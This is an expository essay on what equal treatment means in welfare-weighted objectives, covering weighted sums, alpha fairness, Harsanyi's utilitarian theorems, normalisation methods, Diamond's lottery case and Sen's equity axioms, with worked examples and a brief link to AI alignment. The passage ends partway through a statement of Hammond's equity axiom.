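# What Equal Treatment Requires When an Objective Weighs Many People's Welfare

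## Equal weights, equal outcomes and the sum of welfare

Many decisions help some people more than others. A health service that pays for one treatment has less money for the next, a tax reform has winners and losers, and a bank's loan software turns some applicants down. A welfare-weighted objective is a formula for scoring the options in such decisions. For each option, it multiplies a number for how well off each affected person would be by that person's weight, then adds up the results. The option with the highest total counts as best.

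The formula belongs to social choice theory, the branch of economics and philosophy that studies how to combine many people's preferences or welfare into a single judgement. Engineers now need it too. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) argues that once an AI system's decisions affect more than one person, someone has to reconcile what those people want, and that the standard way of training language models on human feedback mostly leaves this problem unaddressed.

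Equal weights can leave people with very unequal lives, even though they seem the natural way to treat people equally in such a formula. A weighted sum that aims at equal lives will usually need unequal weights, as simple algebra shows.

### The weighted sum

Number the people 1 to n and write x for an outcome. Each person is a stakeholder, meaning someone whose welfare the objective counts. Person i has a utility uᵢ(x), which here is a number standing for how well off i is in outcome x, and a welfare weight wᵢ. The objective is

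W(x) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

If w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 1, a unit of utility for person 1 adds as much to W as two units for person 2. If the weights are equal, a unit adds the same amount whoever receives it, and W becomes the utilitarian sum.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes an equal-weight objective for allocating donor hearts. In the paper, utility measures how strongly a stakeholder favours an outcome, and each stakeholder's preferences are a vector of numbers, one for each feature of the outcome. The method scales every vector to the same length and averages them. Optimising a policy for that average is the same as maximising the equal-weight sum. The common length is a convention, and the paper mentions another that would also work. The choice matters because doubling one person's scale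 has the same effect as doubling that person's weight, and utility has no natural unit to fix the scale.

### Anonymity and the Pareto principle

Two conditions on such rules are widely accepted. One is anonymity, which requires that the score stay the same when people swap utility levels. In an example from Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism* (2002), seven people have utilities (7, 2, 8, 2, 4, 4, 2). An anonymous rule ranks this list equally with (4, 8, 4, 2, 7, 2, 2), which contains the same numbers in a different order. Moulin calls the condition symmetry and interprets it as "equal treatment of equals": nothing about a person except their utility may affect the ranking. A weighted sum satisfies anonymity only if the weights are equal. With weights of 1 and 2, for example, the utilities (3, 1) score 5 and the utilities (1, 3) score 7.

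*A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) formally defines two versions of the Pareto principle. Under weak Pareto, an outcome is better if it makes everyone better off. Under strong Pareto, an outcome is better if at least one person gains and nobody loses. Both versions rule out making everyone worse off for the sake of equality. A score that measures only how evenly people share, such as one based on the Gini index of inequality, violates both versions because it gives the same rating whether two people are both at utility 2 or both at utility 5.

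Neither condition puts much limit on who gets what. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no available alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off, and Moulin points out that giving everything to one person is typically Pareto optimal.

### From the sum to the worst-off person

Adding is only one way to turn a list of utilities into a score. Economists use the term social welfare function for any rule that turns such a list into a score or ranking, and two rivals to the sum come up constantly. Maximin ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person. The Nash product multiplies everyone's gains over a baseline; it comes out of John Nash's work on bargaining. With the baseline at zero, all three rules belong to one family, which Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, present as "alpha fairness". For positive utilities the formula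 is

W(u) = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α), for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1

W(u) = Σ log uᵢ, for α = 1

The number α sets the function's inequality aversion, or how much extra importance it gives to gains for the worse off. At α = 0 the formula is the utilitarian sum. At α = 1 it is the sum of the logarithms of each person's welfare, which equals the logarithm of the Nash product and so ranks outcomes the same way. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches maximin.

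Suppose one person is at utility 1, another is at utility 9, and each could gain one unit. At α = 0, either gain adds 1 to the score. At α = 1, the worse-off person's gain adds 0.69 and the other's adds 0.11. At α = 2, the gains add 0.5 and 0.011, a ratio of 45 to 1.

Maximin depends only on the utility of the worst-off person. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, it therefore ranks the utilities (1, 2, 5), (1, 3, 5) and (1, 3, 6) equally. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next worst-off person, and so on up the list, so it ranks the three in increasing order. It satisfies strong Pareto, while maximin satisfies only weak Pareto.

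Moulin derives the family from requirements. Start with continuous, anonymous rules under which more utility for anyone is an improvement, and add three demands. People whose utility is the same in two outcomes should not affect the comparison between them. Multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number should not change any ranking. And a transfer of utility that narrows the gap between two people, leaving their total alone, should never lower the score. Only the family above is left, with leximin as its limit. The sum scrapes through the last test, since a transfer of that kind leaves its score where it was. (It takes further axioms to separate the sum from leximin.)

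So anonymity does not determine which kind of equality to aim for. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) checks the mean, the minimum and the Nash product against a set of axioms and finds that all three are symmetric, meaning that they ignore the order in which people are listed. But the mean gives the same score to balanced and unbalanced lists of utilities with the same total, and the minimum can stay the same when someone other than the worst off gains. The Nash product avoids both faults as long as utilities are positive.

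Moulin's example of a shared radio shows how much the outcomes of anonymous rules can differ, even though each rule gives everyone the same weight. There are five stations, and each person in the room likes exactly one of them, with utility 1 while it plays and 0 otherwise. Maximising the sum means playing the most popular station all day, so fans of the other four never hear the station they like. Maximin gives each station a fifth of the time, however few fans it has. The Nash product gives each station time in proportion to its number of fans.

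The rules also require different information about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that maximin requires only knowing whether one person's level of welfare is higher than another's. The sum requires comparing gains and losses, such as how much more B gains than A loses. Both are interpersonal comparisons, but in some settings one is much easier to make than the other.

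### One resource, two people

Suppose A and B share one unit of a resource such as money, with A getting s and B getting 1 − s. A's utility is 10√s and B's is 4√(1 − s). Both have diminishing returns, and A gets two and a half times as much utility as B from a share of the same size. All splits that use up the resource are Pareto optimal, so the Pareto principle does not help to choose among them.

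The equal-weight sum is largest when moving slightly more of the resource to A would raise A's utility by as much as it lowers B's. Marginal utility is 5/√s for A and 2/√(1 − s) for B. These are equal when s/(1 − s) = 25/4, so A gets 25/29 of the resource, about 86%. A's utility is then 9.28 and B's is 1.49.

Outcomes are equal when 10√s = 4√(1 − s). Squaring both sides gives 100s = 16(1 − s), so A gets 4/29, about 14%, and both have a utility of 3.71. Maximin leads to the same split, because any other would leave someone below 3.71. Equal shares give A 7.07 and B 2.83. The Nash product also peaks at equal shares here, but only because the two utility curves have the same shape. The product is 40√(s(1 − s)), and the 10 and the 4 don't affect where it peaks.

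| Rule | A's share | A's utility | B's utility | Total | B's weight as a multiple of A's, for a weighted sum to give this split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum (α = 0) | 86% | 9.28 | 1.49 | 10.77 | 1 |
| Nash product (α = 1), equal shares | 50% | 7.07 | 2.83 | 9.90 | 2.5 |
| α = 2 | 35% | 5.93 | 3.22 | 9.15 | 3.39 |
| Maximin, equal outcomes | 14% | 3.71 | 3.71 | 7.43 | 6.25 |

At the equal-outcome split, a small extra amount of the resource adds 13.46 per unit to A's welfare and 2.15 to B's. Maximizing an equal-weight sum would therefore mean shifting the resource to A until A had 86% of it. To offset A's advantage at the equal-outcome split, B's weight must be 6.25 times A's, which is the figure in the last row.

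A sum with those weights is not anonymous, since it scores the utilities (3, 1) at 9.25 and (1, 3) at 19.75. Maximin is anonymous and gives the same split, so a formula can produce equal outcomes without favouring a particular person. Equal outcomes require either unequal weights or a good deal of inequality aversion, and in this case either one reduces total utility by 31%.

Weights and inequality aversion are separate settings, and a designer can use both. *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026), which studies algorithms for dividing goods, uses a general form in which each person's term has its own weight and all the terms share one exponent. If A has ten times B's weight in the example, A gets 99.8% of the resource under the sum and 91% under the Nash product. As α rises further, the effect of the weights fades and A's share falls back toward 14%. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves a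 similar result for choosing which preference data to collect. If a single option is best for the worst-off person, the weighted and unweighted objectives both select it when inequality aversion is high enough, whatever the positive weights.

The rows of the table disagree only because A and B have different utility functions. If both had the utility 10√s, every row would read 50%. *Equality of What?*, a lecture by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1979), makes this point about the utilitarian sum. When everyone has the same utility function, dividing a fixed cake to maximise the sum also makes everyone's total utility equal. Sen called this "egalitarianism by serendipity". The even split results from diminishing returns, not from any weight on equality of utility itself in the sum.

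Chen and Hooker ran a comparison of this kind on loans. They used a German dataset of 1,000 people with good or bad credit ratings, trained a model to predict who would repay, and divided a fixed fund among 200 test applicants. An applicant's utility was the size of the loan multiplied by the predicted chance of repayment. Although the objective had no term for age, maximising the sum of utilities gave applicants aged 35 and over a larger share of what they had requested than it gave younger applicants, who had good ratings less often (65% against 76%). Maximising the Nash product instead spread the loans more evenly between the groups but lowered the overall share of requested money that applicants received. The experiment was small and its loan requests were randomly generated, but as with A and B, the money goes where the formula predicts the most utility per unit.

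### Four meanings of equal treatment

"Equal treatment" can describe the rule, the weights, the resources or the lives people end up with.

A symmetric rule does not depend on who people are. This is useful because it excludes plain favouritism, but in the example a symmetric rule could still give A either 86% or 14%.

Equal weights make a unit of utility count the same for A and B, so the best split is the one where a little more of the resource would benefit each of them equally. Defenders of the sum, such as the philosopher Richard Hare, thought this is what giving equal weight to equal interests means. Sen accepted it as one interpretation but not the only one. Giving A and B equal total utility could also be described as giving equal weight to equal interests, and when people differ in how much they benefit from the resource, one interpretation can favor A while the other favors B.

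Dividing resources equally doesn't require measuring utility. Economists who study fair allocation often ask whether anyone would prefer another person's bundle to their own. In the example, only the 50% split passes this test. When A gets 86%, B would rather have A's share, and when A gets 14%, A would rather have B's. Both unequal splits also fail a related test, that nobody should do worse than under an equal split. The obvious objection to equal shares is that they leave A with a utility of 7.07 and B with 2.83, so they do nothing to make up for B getting less out of the same resources.

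Equal final welfare answers that complaint but lowers total welfare, since B gains 2.23 and A loses 5.57 compared with the utilitarian split. Whether that loss is justified seems to depend on what the utilities measure. Moulin imagines a town along a single road, with people living at both ends, that must place one public facility. Placing it at the median resident's home minimises the total distance, while placing it at the midpoint of the road minimises the distance for whoever lives furthest away. Moulin finds the median more appealing for a swimming pool, because isolated residents chose to live where they do. The midpoint has the better case for a post office or a police station, which meets a basic need.

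For a theorem, a survey, a government formula or a trained model, we need to find out which of these equalities the objective secures and who does worse because it does not secure the others.

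## Harsanyi's equal-weight sum of utilities

For a long time, utilitarians added up people's welfare without arguing that they should. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all took the sum for granted. The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for it, in papers of 1953 and 1955. Both derive a sum from rules for choosing between gambles, but it is harder to show that the sum should give everyone's welfare equal weight.

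### Utility from gambles

Harsanyi relied on expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. Suppose Ann likes bananas most, then apples, then coconuts. We can set her utility for a coconut at 0 and for a banana at 1. If she thinks a sure apple is exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, her utility for an apple is 0.6. Anyone whose preferences obey the theory's axioms has utilities like these and always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is found by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results.

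Economists call these numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and "utility" has that meaning throughout this section. A person's utility for an outcome measures how strongly they prefer it, judged by the risks they would take to get it. The zero and unit are arbitrary, so a scale with coconuts at 20 and bananas at 120 describes the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

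### An equal chance of being anyone

In Harsanyi's 1953 argument, an impartial observer ranks policies for a society while imagining an equal chance of being any of its members, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Harsanyi assumed that the observer obeys expected utility theory, and that an observer who was certain to be Ann would rank policies exactly as Ann does. He called the second assumption the principle of acceptance.

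Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011), in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, write the result as

V(z, ℓ) = Σ zᵢUᵢ(ℓ)

Here zᵢ is the chance of being person i, and Uᵢ(ℓ) is that person's expected utility under policy ℓ. With n people and equal chances, every zᵢ is 1/n. These chances are the weights on people's utilities, so V is average utility. If the population size is fixed, ranking policies by average utility gives the same order as ranking them by the utilitarian sum.

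In the previous section's example, A and B share one unit of a resource. The utilitarian split gave them utilities of 9.28 and 1.49, and the equal-outcome split gave them 3.71 each. If those numbers are the observer's utilities for being A and being B, an equal chance of being either under the utilitarian split has an average utility of 5.39, which the observer prefers to a certain 3.71. So an observer with no reason to favour A over B still chooses the split that gives B much less utility than A.

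The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment to reach a different conclusion. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008), explain that Rawls thought Harsanyi's observer was gambling with the basic institutions of society. Rawls's choosers know less about their society than Harsanyi's observer does, and choose the institutions that do best for the worst-off group, measured by goods such as income and opportunities. Harsanyi objected to giving any group absolute priority, since people deciding together normally accept some trade-off between one group's gains and another's losses.

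The observer also needs a way to compare being Ann with being Bob. In Harsanyi's set-up, one utility function covers every pair of a person and an outcome, so a comparison between two people becomes a comparison within the observer's own preferences. The observer still has to get those preferences right. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that this is hard but not hopeless. If genes, education and experience fully explain why people's tastes differ, then a single set of psychological laws links anyone's circumstances and character to their utility, and we can try to estimate it. We will make mistakes, especially about people whose backgrounds are far from our own, but a mistaken comparison is still meaningful. He conceded that we might be unable to judge some cases, such as how much other people really enjoy an esoteric kind of abstract art. d’Aspremont and Gevers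 (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, are less hopeful. They think fully rational observers can disagree completely about how sharply each person's utility levels off as income rises, and that social choice theory can hardly settle the matter.

### The aggregation theorem

The 1955 argument doesn't ask anyone to imagine being someone else. It concerns lotteries over outcomes for the whole society, and Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state it with three conditions:

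- **Expected utility.** Each person's preferences over lotteries obey expected utility theory, and so does society's ranking of them. "Society's ranking" can just be one person's view of what would be best overall.
- **Strong Pareto.** The strong Pareto principle applies to lotteries as well as to certain outcomes. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is too.
- **Independent prospects.** For each person, there are two lotteries that this person ranks differently and everyone else finds equally good.

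Under these conditions, society's utility for any lottery p is

v₀(p) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(p) + c

where vᵢ is person i's utility, c is a constant and every weight wᵢ is positive. Once we have picked a scale for each utility function, only one set of weights will do. Harsanyi used the third condition in his proof without stating it. If we drop it, the formula survives but the weights may no longer be unique or positive. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, which people with different beliefs do not.

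Gustafsson and Kowalczyk turn the proof into a problem about fruit. Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries, and both like bananas most and coconuts least. On each person's own scale, a coconut is 0 and a banana is 1. Say that Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6 and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.5. On society's scale, giving each person a coconut scores 0 and giving each a banana scores 1. The problem is to find x, society's score for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

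We start with outcomes in which one of them gets a coconut. Let w be society's score when Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut, and v its score when Bob gets a banana and Ann a coconut. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, strong Pareto requires society to follow Ann's preferences. For her, an apple is as good as a 60% chance of a banana, so an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob scores 0.6w. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann scores 0.5v.

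Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has a half chance of an apple either way, and Bob has a half chance of a strawberry either way. Neither minds which toss they face, so society must be indifferent too. The first toss is worth 0.5x to society, and the second is worth half of 0.6w plus half of 0.5v. Therefore

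x = 0.6w + 0.5v

which is a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's.

Inequality between Ann and Bob stops counting when the coin tosses are compared. The first toss leaves them in much the same position, either both with fruit they like or both with coconuts, while the second always leaves one of them with a coconut and the other with something better. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has a reason to prefer the first toss. Strong Pareto rules out that preference, because neither toss is worse for Ann or for Bob. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017), mentions this as a principled reason to reject Pareto conditions for gambles, even for people who accept them for outcomes that are certain.

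### Weights without a unit

The theorem requires only that w and v be positive and, since giving each person a banana scores 1, that they add up to 1. Setting w at 0.9 and v at 0.1 would satisfy all three conditions, and whenever there was one banana to give away, Ann would get it and Bob would get a coconut.

Demanding equal weights doesn't fix the problem, because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary. If we multiply all of Bob's utilities by ten and divide his weight by ten, nobody's preferences change and society's score for every outcome stays the same. For example, Bob's strawberry adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the score before the change and 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 after it.

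The lopsided ranking can also be written as an equal-weight sum. If we rescale Ann's utilities so that her banana is worth 0.9, and Bob's so that his is worth 0.1, both weights become 1 and Ann still gets the banana every time. Fleurbaey and colleagues report that Sen objected to this feature of the theorem. A weighted utilitarian should keep the same weights whatever people's utility functions are, but Harsanyi's weights change whenever we choose a different scale for someone.

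"Equal weights" therefore means nothing until Ann's and Bob's utilities are in the same unit, and Harsanyi agreed that we cannot add them before then. In 1955 he derived the plain average by returning to the idea of an observer with an equal chance of being anyone. A forum post, *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, quotes the passage, in which he says that a rational person's impartial preferences must follow the "arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals in the society". He thought this needed no further ethical assumption. But the observer gets the common unit by comparing different people's lives, so anyone who doubts those comparisons will doubt the unit too.

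Anonymity can also supply a unit, provided we can already tell when two people are equally well off. Call two levels of well-being *high* and *low*. If swapping who has which level leaves society's score unchanged, then

u_Ann(high) + u_Bob(low) = u_Ann(low) + u_Bob(high)

Rearranging gives

u_Ann(high) − u_Ann(low) = u_Bob(high) − u_Bob(low)

A rise from a low level of welfare to a high one must add the same amount for Ann as for Bob, which puts their utilities on one scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use this step to get from Harsanyi's weighted sum to an unweighted one. It is hard to apply because someone has to find two levels at which Ann and Bob are equally well off.

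### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Sen raised another objection in 1976, and the economist John Weymark later made it precise. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, but Harsanyi's theorem adds up numbers that describe how people choose between gambles, and none of its conditions ensures that those numbers measure welfare.

In an example from Fleurbaey and colleagues, each person's welfare is the cube of their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. A rule that adds utilities therefore adds the cube roots of welfare. The cube root rises more slowly as welfare increases, so the rule gives extra importance to gains for people with little welfare. It belongs to the alpha-fairness family in the previous section, with α equal to two thirds.

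Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use the square root of welfare as utility. Suppose two people have 5 units of welfare each in one outcome, while in another the first person has 10 and the second has none. Total welfare is 10 in both, but the utilities add up to 4.47 in the equal outcome and 3.16 in the unequal one, so the equal outcome ranks higher. This ranking is an equal-weight sum of utilities, and it is also averse to inequality in welfare.

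Even if Sen is right, the theorem ties attitudes to inequality to attitudes to risk. A person whose utility is the square root of their welfare would rather have 5 units for certain than toss a coin for 10 or nothing, and a sum of such utilities also favours sharing. If everyone were neutral about risks to their welfare, the sum of utilities would rank outcomes by total welfare, as utilitarians want. But it is hard to believe that everyone should be neutral, because staking all your welfare on a coin toss that doubles it or wipes it out would then be just as good as keeping what you have. If we add anonymity, as in the previous derivation, everyone must have the same attitude to such risks, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call incredible.

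Harsanyi denied that these utilities reflect only a taste for gambling. His dictionary entry gives a test for comparing one person's gains. Someone gains more from moving from A to A′ than from moving from B to B′ exactly when they prefer a coin toss between A′ and B to a coin toss between B′ and A. On this view, the risks people will take for something are evidence of how much it matters to them. Harsanyi also argued in 1955 that a rational and impartial person has to act *as if* they were comparing different people's gains, even when they lack the facts to do so objectively.

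Greaves defends Harsanyi in another way. She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not refer to one definite quantity, so there was no exact measure for him to get wrong. He proposed a precise meaning and showed that utilitarianism, understood in that way, follows from his premises. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow her comparison with the size of a box. If I say that your box is twice the size of mine, I might mean its side length, its face area or its volume, and we may need to choose which one we mean.

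This seems a fair account of the word's history, but the choice of measure affects who gets what. Suppose two people have the same best, middling and worst outcomes. The cautious one would give up the middling outcome only for an 80% chance of the best, while the bolder one would settle for 50%. Moving from worst to middling is then worth 0.8 to the cautious person and 0.5 to the bolder one. If there is only enough medicine to move one of them from worst to middling, an equal-weight sum gives it to the cautious one. Harsanyi would say that the middling outcome matters more to that person. Sen could reply that both might benefit equally and differ only in how they feel about risk. Other measures need assumptions of their own. Asking how many years in one state of health are as good as a single year in a better one, for example, assumes that a life's welfare is the sum of its welfare over time.

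### Two ways to fix the unit

Some economists and philosophers have tried to set the unit by a formula, without measuring anyone's welfare directly, an approach called normalisation. Relative utilitarianism gives each person's best outcome a utility of 1 and their worst a utility of 0, then adds these utilities with equal weights. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived it from axioms in 1999, using rules that have to work for many possible sets of preferences.

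Karni and Weymark derive the equal-weight sum from a single set of preferences by adding an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's conditions. Suppose Ann prefers lottery p, Bob prefers lottery q, and everyone else is indifferent. The strength of Ann's preference is how much p improves on q on her 0-to-1 scale, and the strength of Bob's is how much q improves on p on his. If the two strengths are equal, the axiom requires society to be indifferent between p and q. Switching from q to p raises society's utility by Ann's weight times the common strength and lowers it by Bob's weight times the same strength, so society can be indifferent only if the two weights are equal.

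The axiom relies on a moral decision to treat these strengths as comparable. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their method treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they do not.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord prefer to equalise variance, which measures how widely a person's utilities spread around their average. They divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance) before adding them. They argue that this is the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say.

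The two methods can pick different options. Suppose seven friends are choosing one of ten films. Three like only film 1 and find the other nine equally dull. The other four like films 6 to 10 equally and find films 1 to 5 equally dull. On the 0-to-1 scale, each friend gives 1 to a film they like and 0 to a film they don't. The standard deviation of each friend's scores is 0.3 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, so dividing by it makes a liked film worth 3.33 to each friend in the first group and 2 to each in the second.

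| Scale | Score of film 1 | Score of each of films 6 to 10 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1, worst 0 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 4 × 1 = 4 | One of films 6 to 10 |
| Equal variance | 3 × 3.33 = 10 | 4 × 2 = 8 | Film 1 |

Both results have some claim to give the friends an equal say. Under the first scale, nobody can add more than 1 to any film's score, so the larger group wins, as it would in a vote. Equal variance adjusts for how often each friend has a preference. Of the 45 pairs that the ten films make, someone who likes only film 1 has a preference in 9, and someone who likes five films has one in 25. Equal variance therefore gives the friends who like only film 1 stronger preferences in the pairs they care about. Each friend's squared preference strengths then add up to 100 over all the pairs (9 × 3.33² or 25 × 2²).

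Under either method, changing the list of films can change which one wins. Suppose an eleventh film is added that nobody wants. The three friends find it merely dull, but the four dread it, placing it as far below their dull films as those are below the ones they like. On the best-and-worst scale, the gap between a liked film and a dull one shrinks to 0.5 for each of the four. Their combined scores now put each of films 6 to 10 ahead of film 1 by 2, while the three friends' scores put film 1 ahead by 3, so film 1 wins instead.

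Listing an option more than once can change the variance method's choice. If the cinema lists eight more screenings of film 1 as separate options, the three friends like 9 of the 18 options. Their standard deviation rises to 0.5, and the other four's falls to 0.45. Film 1 then scores 6, while films 6 to 10 each score 8.9. A fixed list of outcomes would prevent both tricks, but whoever drew up the list would have some power over the weights.

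Giving people an equal say is also different from giving equal concern to what they stand to lose. If one person's worst outcome is eviction and another's is watching a dull film, both methods can give them the same influence.

A's and B's utilities were 10√s and 4√(1 − s), where s is A's share. Rescaling each person's utility to run from 0 at worst to 1 at best gives √s and √(1 − s), and the sum is now largest when they get half each. Equalising variance over all possible splits gives the same answer, because the two curves are mirror images. On the original numbers, either method amounts to giving B 2.5 times A's weight. This is a sensible correction if the 10 and the 4 were only arbitrary choices of scale. But if A gets 2.5 times as much welfare as B from the same share, the methods discard that difference and still leave B worse off than A. Making their welfare equal would require giving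 B 6.25 times A's weight.

### Giving it to one person or tossing a coin

A common unit doesn't settle every question about equal treatment. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond described a government with one indivisible good and two identical people, A and B, who both want it. The government could give it to A outright or toss a fair coin for it. Epstein and Segal start from this case in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992).

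Suppose the good is worth 1 to whoever gets it and going without is worth 0. Giving it to A produces an expected utility of 1 for A and 0 for B. Tossing a coin gives each of them an expected utility of a half. Both totals are 1, so the two options tie under the equal-weight sum. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives B a fair chance.

The indifference comes from applying expected utility theory to society. If the outcome where A gets the good is as good as the outcome where B gets it, the theory's independence axiom makes every gamble between them equally good, including one that A is certain to win. Many people would reject this conclusion. After a ship sank in 1841, one of its sailors helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at the sailor's trial said the victims should have been chosen by lot, because only something like a lottery puts people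 with equal rights on an equal footing.

Epstein and Segal drop the independence axiom for society but keep it for individuals. In its place they require a coin toss to be strictly better whenever society is indifferent between two options and some people disagree about them. With a few other conditions, this leads to a formula that contains squares and products of expected utilities. One version for two people is

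W = λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂, with 0 ≤ λ < 1

Giving the good to A scores λ, and tossing a coin scores (λ + 1)/2, which is higher whenever λ < 1. At λ = 1 the formula becomes the square of the total, which ranks options the same way the sum does, so the two options tie.

Equal chances still leave someone with nothing. Grant and colleagues discuss Marc Fleurbaey's case in which a third option is a compromise that each person finds exactly as good as a half chance of the good. Each person's expected utility is one half under both the coin and the compromise, so a rule based only on people's chances cannot distinguish them. Someone who cares about the final distribution will prefer the compromise, because nobody ends up worse off than anyone else. Grant and colleagues describe one family of rules that can favour fair chances and another that can favour equal results. With three or more people, and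 under mild conditions, the only rules in both families are utilitarian, and the utilitarian sum is the same for all three options.

In his 1975 reply to Diamond, Harsanyi denied that lotteries make an allocation fairer. Even if they did, he argued, an official lottery would add nothing, because accidents of birth and life history have already subjected everyone to "the great biological lottery produced by nature". He gave the example of using genetic engineering to reshuffle people's genes at random. If random allocation were valuable in itself, this might seem fairer than accepting the genes people were born with, but hardly anyone would think so. He also thought that people who find the sum not egalitarian enough should give up the Pareto condition and keep expected utility theory for society.

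The genes example shows that official lotteries are not special, but it is less informative about A and B, who are identical and have not yet had any lottery between them. Epstein and Segal agree that reshuffling genes would be no improvement, but they think so because nature has already drawn lots and one fair draw is enough. The sum gives reshuffling and leaving things alone the same value, so it cannot explain why reshuffling seems wrong.

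Stopping after one draw has an odd effect on the weights. An objector can ask why, if a toss was fair before A won, the government shouldn't toss again afterwards, and so on forever. Epstein and Segal answer that once A has won, A and B no longer have equal claims, so the government has to update its objective. In their example, two people will share two units of money, and one of them will also get a unit of health. Health is worth 10, one unit of money is worth 2 and two units are worth 3. A government that maximises the product of their expected utilities would toss a coin for the health and plan to give each person one unit of money.

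Suppose person 1 wins. Sticking to the plan gives utilities of 12 and 2, with a product of 24. Giving all the money to person 2 would give 10 and 3, with a product of 30, so a government that used the same formula again would break its plan. To keep to it, the government must switch to

W* = u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂

which scores the plan at 172 and the change at 156. The new coefficients come from the result that the coin ruled out, in which person 2 would have had 12 and person 1 would have had 2. The formula treated the two people identically before the toss, and it can honour that toss only by giving extra weight to the person who won.

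## Sen's example of a person who gains less from the same income

Diamond's two people were identical, so maximizing the sum gave no reason to favour either of them. Amartya Sen's best-known objection to the sum concerns people who differ in how much they get out of money. He introduced it in his 1973 book *On Economic Inequality* and returned to it in *Equality of What?* In his example, someone has to divide a fixed income between a disabled person and a "pleasure-wizard", who gets twice as much utility as the disabled person from any income. Utility here means how well off a person is, and Sen assumed that we can compare both levels and gains of utility between people.

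Suppose the disabled person, Ida, and the pleasure-wizard, Jon, have an income of 100 to share. Jon's utility from an income of y is √y, and Ida's is half that, ½√y. With 50 each, Jon's utility is 7.07 and Ida's is 3.54. An extra unit of income would then do Jon twice as much good as Ida, so, as with A and B, maximizing the sum means moving money to him until their marginal utilities are equal. Jon ends up with 80 and Ida with 20, which reduces her utility from half of his to a quarter (2.24 against 8.94).

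Sen described this person as "doubly worse off" because she benefits less from money and also receives less of it. *Income Anonymity* (2023) adds that when two people differ greatly in how well they turn consumption into utility, maximizing the sum of their utilities gives nearly everything to one of them.

The result depends on how the disability affects what a person gains from extra income. Suppose that Ida has to spend 20 on equipment and enjoys the rest of her income as much as Jon would, so that her utility is √(y − 20). At equal incomes, an extra unit would raise her utility more than his. Maximizing the sum of their utilities gives her 60 and Jon 40, and both end up with a utility of 6.32. Sen accepted this. His objection covers only people who have lower total utility and also gain less from extra income at the relevant points, whether or not they are disabled. Chronic pain that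 spoils most of what money can buy may have both effects, but the cost of a wheelchair probably doesn't.

A utilitarian could also avoid this result by choosing how to scale utility. If we define a unit of utility as whatever has the same moral importance for everyone, then wanting to help Ida just means that her marginal utility is high. Sen thought this defence met little resistance because it has so little content. The numbers would no longer describe how well Ida and Jon are doing, so maximising their sum would only restate an earlier moral judgement.

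### Two equity axioms

Sen turned his objection into a condition called the weak equity axiom. It applies when one person would be worse off than another whenever their incomes were the same. In the version in *Rawls versus Bentham* (Sen 1974), the best division of a fixed total income must give that person at least as much income as the other. The 1973 version required giving that person more.

Ida is worse off than Jon whenever their incomes are equal, so the axiom applies to them and requires that she get at least 50. Maximizing the sum gives her 20, which violates the axiom. Sen's proof covers any case in which Ida's utility is a fixed fraction m of Jon's at the same income. Their marginal utilities are then equal only if Jon's marginal utility at his income is m times what it would be at Ida's income. Since m is below 1 and marginal utility falls as income rises, Jon must have the larger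 income.

The 1974 axiom still permits a wide range of splits, including equal incomes and giving everything to Ida. According to *Income Anonymity*, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin holds that social welfare depends on the distribution of incomes, not on the utility people derive from them. This view leads to 50 each, which the stricter 1973 version of the axiom rules out.

The economist Peter Hammond proposed a condition about welfare itself in 1976. Take two outcomes, u and v, that differ only for persons i and j. Hammond's equity axiom is

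if uᵢ < vᵢ ≤ vⱼ < uⱼ, then v is at least as good as u

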